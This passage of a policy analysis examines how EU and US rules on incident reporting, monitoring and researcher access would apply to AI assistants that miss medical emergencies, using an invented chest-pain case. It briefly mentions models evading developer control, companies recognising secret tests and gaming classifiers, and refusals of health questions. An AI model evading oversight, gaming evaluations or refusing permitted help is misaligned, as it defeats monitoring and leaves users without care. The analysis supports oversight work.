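| Emergencies missed when spread over 12 turns | 20% | 19% | 3% | 5% |
| Non-emergencies sent to hospital | 10% | 11% | 45% | 12% |

A company that tested only single messages would think the keyword rule worked. But the rule does almost nothing for users like the one in the chest-pain conversation, who never used the keywords.

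Blanket caution misses the fewest emergencies but sends almost half of the other users to hospital. If there are 20 non-emergencies for every emergency described over several turns, it causes about 41 unnecessary hospital visits for each additional emergency it catches. The symptom summary misses slightly more emergencies but causes fewer than three unnecessary visits for each additional one it catches. It is the better repair unless the startup can make the cautious version much more selective.

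If the startup's engineers keep adjusting the instructions until all 58 failed conversations go well, the repair may still fail in others. They should design it using half of the conversations, then test it on the other half and on new cases with different symptoms.

After releasing the repair, the startup should count failures for several weeks, because one lower count may not show that the repair worked. Suppose it confirms 41 failures the following week. If the average were still 58, a count that low would occur in only about 1% of weeks. But the week that set off the alarm may have been unusually bad. If the update had raised the average only to 48, the startup would see 41 or fewer failures in about 17% of weeks even if the repair did nothing. It should also replay new failures on the repaired and unrepaired versions.

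## Covering general-purpose assistants that are not regulated as devices

Suppose the 58-year-old with indigestion had typed the same messages into a general-purpose assistant with no health branding, received the same replies, and had the same heart attack. The daughter would have sent her screenshots to the help desk of a large AI company. Because that company offers its assistant for any task, it would probably not have to file a device report or follow a surveillance plan.

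General-purpose assistants that are not regulated as devices are the more common case. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Other laws apply to the companies behind these assistants, but few would require them to report the heart attack to anyone.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has its own form of postmarket surveillance. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to gather and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, including serious harm to one person's health, within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone died.

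Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, such as a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, or if it has a use listed in Annex III. The list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A general assistant may do emergency triage every day, but the list depends on intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. The assistant is therefore not high-risk under the Act, for almost the same reason that the EU MDR does not cover it.

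The Act does have a provision for general-purpose systems that "deployers" could put to a high-risk use. National authorities must work with the Commission's AI Office if they think such a system breaks the rules. That could help if a hospital used a general assistant to sort patients. Someone using the assistant at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

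If a general assistant counted as high-risk, the chest-pain case would probably be reportable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an AI system as a cause of harm, including indirect harm, if the harm would probably not have happened without it. In one example, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The assistant in the chest-pain case made the same kind of mistake, with no doctor involved. The draft excludes harm from unexpected use or user error, but describing symptoms one at a time is neither. The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version.

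#### The new dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
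| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026 because legislators did not postpone their chapter. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates, so the two articles should have little effect before December 2027. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

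#### Assistants that are also devices

As a medical device, the startup's assistant would come under both the AI Act and the EU MDR. Its maker could add the AI Act's monitoring requirements to its existing surveillance plan. The maker would report the missed heart attack only under the EU MDR, because Article 73 limits AI Act reports about medical devices to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An assistant that systematically gave less urgent advice to one ethnic group might require an AI Act report. The draft guidance leaves its own example blank, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked the public for examples of how the reporting systems should fit together.

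The Commission's December 2025 proposal on medical devices would remove most of this overlap. It would move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The July amendments left them in Section A.

### Incident reports for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act comes much closer to covering the general assistant. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", whatever purpose they state for the model. The definition of a serious incident is the same as in Article 73, so one death or one serious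 injury could be enough to require a report.

Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A signatory reports a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to mental or physical health within 15 days. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. The signatory then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

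If the user lived in France and the daughter wrote on 2 March 2026, the company's first report would be due by 17 March and would set out the chain of events that led to the harm. The final report would also have to analyze the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as near misses. For a multi-turn failure, that analysis is more useful than the FDA's device form.

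Read literally, Article 55 requires a company to report even a single missed heart attack. This seems the better reading, though it is uncertain whether the AI Office expects such reports. "Systemic risk" determines which models the article covers, but the definition of a serious incident mentions only the harm. Companies can argue that the article exists to control systemic risk, which the Act ties to high-impact capabilities and large-scale effects, and that ordinary bad advice does not qualify. However, the code lists risks to public health among the types of systemic risk.

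The Commission's draft guidance does not settle when companies must report serious incidents under Article 55, because it expressly excludes that article. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a November 2025 form for these reports, but a form covers the content of a report rather than its deadline.

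Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although it was in contact with the AI Office about it. The article also reported that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Companies that are unsure whether they must report break-ins are unlikely to volunteer reports about health advice.

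The AI Office now has enforcement powers over the companies that provide general-purpose AI models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained those powers. The Office could ask how many health incidents each company has recorded, and a large company that answered "none" would need to explain why.

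However, nobody has to read the conversation. Besides its own monitoring, a signatory is supposed to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Those sources might reveal a death that leads to a lawsuit, as Adam Raine's did, but they would rarely reveal a heart attack that the family never connected with a chatbot.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

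The EU can also regulate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had counted about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal.

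By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the service, undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and give regulators and approved researchers access to data. Systemic risks under the law include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. OpenAI would not have to report the heart attack, but its risk assessment should consider whether ChatGPT reassures people who have dangerous symptoms, and an auditor could ask for the evidence.

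The designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to conversations without a web search. The assistant in the invented conversation had no obvious need to search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission has supervised the service for some time.

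### State laws in the United States

The Petrie-Flom Center essay counts more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states, mostly on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. The laws on the most advanced models require incident reports, but not for events like this one.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The main category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. An incident with one victim can also qualify, but only if someone tampered with or stole the model, or if the developer lost control of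 it.

An assistant that wrongly reassured 1,000 people during heart attacks in one year would therefore not trigger a report, because these would be 1,000 separate incidents and none would be of a kind that must be reported. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but uses similar definitions.

#### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Because the definition depends partly on what a system can do, a company can't avoid it just by saying that it never intended companionship, so the law may well cover general assistants. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027,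 they must also give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and states how many times they referred users to crisis services.

That count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which would make the safeguard seem to be working. The count also omits conversations in which the assistant should have made a referral but didn't. A more useful report would give the number of users who showed clear signs of suicidal intent, the share who received a referral, and the share who later received a dangerous reply anyway.

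SB 243's definition shows that a legislature can regulate an assistant by its capabilities, although the law does not address chest pain. The future of state laws is less certain. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 authorizing the Justice Department to challenge state laws it considers too burdensome. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android*, a law firm's review of comments to the FDA on mental health chatbots, notes that an executive order is not a regulation. It also found that clinicians' groups wanted uniform federal rules to prevent a patchwork of state ones.

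### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce its general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices without deciding whether an assistant is a medical device. If a company advertised that its assistant recognizes emergencies when its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A practice can also be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

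In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

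The FTC could use such demands to obtain internal data on missed emergencies, if a company had collected any. But a company doesn't have to tell the FTC about the daughter's email unless the agency asks, and an investigation usually begins after many people have complained or a case has reached the news.

### What developers publish voluntarily

OpenAI has gone further than the law requires in some respects. In 2025 it estimated from real conversations how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, and it has since published test results for long conversations. It also released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. An assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, so the test can show whether it puts together symptoms from earlier messages. Like other scripted tests, it can't show how a real person would have responded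 to that reply.

No large developer appears to publish how often its assistant under-escalates in real conversations about physical symptoms. Each company chooses what to measure and can stop publishing when the numbers get worse. If one company counts users and another counts messages, nobody can compare their estimates.

The table applies each set of rules to the chest-pain case with a general assistant. The user has survived, and the daughter has emailed the company.

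| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Would the chest-pain case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to one person, among other things | No, because the assistant is not high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same | Yes on a literal reading, but nobody has settled the question |
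| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Regular assessment of systemic risks | Not individually |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, or harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model | No |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly count of crisis referrals | No |
| FTC | Companies that receive a demand | The FTC's own decision to investigate | Only if the FTC asks |
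| Voluntary disclosure | Any developer that chooses to | The developer's own decision | Only if the company chooses |

### Regulating by actual use

Regulators could judge an assistant by how people use it instead of by what its maker says it is for. The Petrie-Flom Center essay argues for this approach under existing US law, though its case is weaker for an unbranded assistant. Congress could avoid the dispute by imposing surveillance duties on any assistant that has more than a set number of health conversations a month. The EU has already written a usage threshold into law with its 45-million-user rule.

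Counting health conversations is harder than counting users. Suppose an assistant has 50 million conversations a month, and two million are about health. The company's classifier finds 90% of those but also mislabels 2% of the others as health, so it counts about 2.8 million. A classifier that finds the same 90% but mislabels only 1% of the others would count about 2.3 million. If the threshold for coverage were 2.5 million, the company could get below it by changing its classifier. A threshold based on total users, with exemptions for products that can't discuss health, would be cruder but harder to manipulate.

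A threshold would also miss small products. A companion app with 200,000 teenage users could do more harm per conversation than a general assistant with 200 million adult users.

The main danger is that a company might refuse health questions to stay below the threshold, just as it might to avoid device status. Arnall Golden Gregory found that some commenters expected AI tools to improve access to mental health care in underserved areas, though most of them said this benefit depended on safeguards. To limit refusals, lawmakers could require only monitoring and reporting above the threshold, without premarket review, and require companies to disclose how often their assistants decline to answer.

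### Treating health features as separate devices

A company could instead put its health functions in a separate product and accept device duties for that product alone. Stanford HAI has similarly recommended requiring companies to designate products they design for therapeutic use in mental health. A separate product would fit existing law, because the FDA can already assess a product's device functions separately. It would also give reviewers a defined set of conversations to monitor.

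But the user in the chest-pain case never opened a health feature. The company would have to detect that the conversation was medical and move it into that feature, perhaps at the first mention of indigestion. If its detector found 95% of medical conversations, the 5% it missed would disproportionately involve people who describe symptoms indirectly and people with delusions who think they are discussing mathematics, as Allan Brooks did. The riskiest conversations might therefore stay in the unmonitored part of the product.

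Imposing device duties on labelled health features but not on ordinary chat windows would also give companies a financial incentive to remove the label. Separate treatment would work only if ordinary chat had some duties too.

### Requiring incident reports without device status

Lawmakers could require companies to report incidents involving any large assistant, whatever its purpose. This would help most in the chest-pain case, because the daughter's email would trigger a reporting deadline and the company would have to investigate. The European Commission could achieve most of this by confirming that Article 55 covers serious harm to one user. California's legislature could add health incidents to SB 53, which already sets a deadline and designates an office to receive reports.

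Companies would object to the cost. Suppose a very large assistant has 100 million health conversations a month, a million of them involve an emergency, and the assistant under-escalates 2% of those, or 20,000. The grader from the earlier examples would flag about 18,000 of these 20,000, along with a million harmless conversations. Reading them all would take about 85,000 hours a month, the work of about 530 clinicians.

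A reporting law could require individual reports of deaths and serious injuries that the company learns about, and a published estimate of everything else. If the true rate were 2%, a random sample of 3,000 emergencies would give an estimate between about 1.5% and 2.5%. If half of the conversations the company flagged as possible emergencies were real ones, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 to find that many, which would take 500 hours. A company with 100 million health conversations a month can afford three or four clinicians. The estimate would still miss emergencies that the company's search failed to flag, so the company should also test the search.

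Privacy is a more serious objection here than for the startup. To find health conversations, the maker of a general assistant has to scan every conversation, including those about work, relationships and politics. Some companies already do this to detect self-harm, as OpenAI's published estimates show, so for them the extra intrusion would come mainly from people reading the sampled conversations. The safeguards suggested for the startup, such as removing names before review, would help too.

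Legal authority is the main obstacle in the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's power covers only software functions that meet the definition of a device, and that some people want other agencies to share the oversight of generative AI. One candidate is the FTC, which can order companies to file "annual or special reports" under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It used this power for companion chatbots in 2025. It could order the largest developers to report each year on emergencies their assistants missed, without first accusing them of anything. Sending the same questions to ten or more companies would generally require White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, but fewer than ten companies probably account for most health conversations.

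Companies could also challenge compulsory reports as forced speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report the number of confirmed missed emergencies should be easier to defend, because that count is less a matter of opinion.

### Opening a public reporting channel

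A public channel would let users, relatives and doctors report harm from any assistant without having to know whether it is regulated as a device. Parts of such a channel already exist. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but only of critical safety incidents. The EU's code asks signatories to tell users about any available channels for reporting to the company or the authorities.

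This is the cheapest proposal and needs the least new law, because reporting would be voluntary. The form should have fields for the product's name, the date, what happened to the person and, if they are willing, a copy of the conversation. Most assistants keep a user's chat history, so the daughter could attach all 12 turns, which is more than a patient can usually provide about a faulty pump.

It would share the weaknesses of the FDA's database, such as duplicate reports and no reliable count of users. An agency would also need the power to demand an answer from the company. Otherwise the daughter's report might sit unread, and the company could say it had never received a complaint.

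### Giving researchers access to the model people use

Researchers can already test many models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages to a model. But the version they test may lack the consumer product's system instructions, memory and safety filters. The Stanford HAI proposal would close that gap by letting outsiders test the version that users get. It would also require developers to report on their performance evaluations and safety protocols.

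With that access, an outside group could replay the chest-pain conversation 200 times a week. If the number of replies recommending routine care rose from 20 to 78, as in the startup's replay, researchers would know within days that something had changed. They could run the same cases on every major assistant, which no single company can easily do, and publish the results in a common format. The tests need not involve real patients, so the privacy risk is close to zero.

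The company might still recognize the test and prepare for it, so the group should keep most of its cases secret and replace them regularly. The group would also need permission to test dangerous topics, because an account that sends hundreds of messages about overdoses may look like misuse and get blocked.

In the EU, approved researchers may be able to combine such tests with data on real use once OpenAI's duty to provide access to ChatGPT data begins in January 2027. They could ask OpenAI for the number of conversations that mention chest symptoms, grouped by length and final advice, without requesting transcripts. If 5% of the long conversations ended with advice to wait, and the researchers' own tests showed that such advice was often wrong, they would have good grounds to ask the Commission to investigate.
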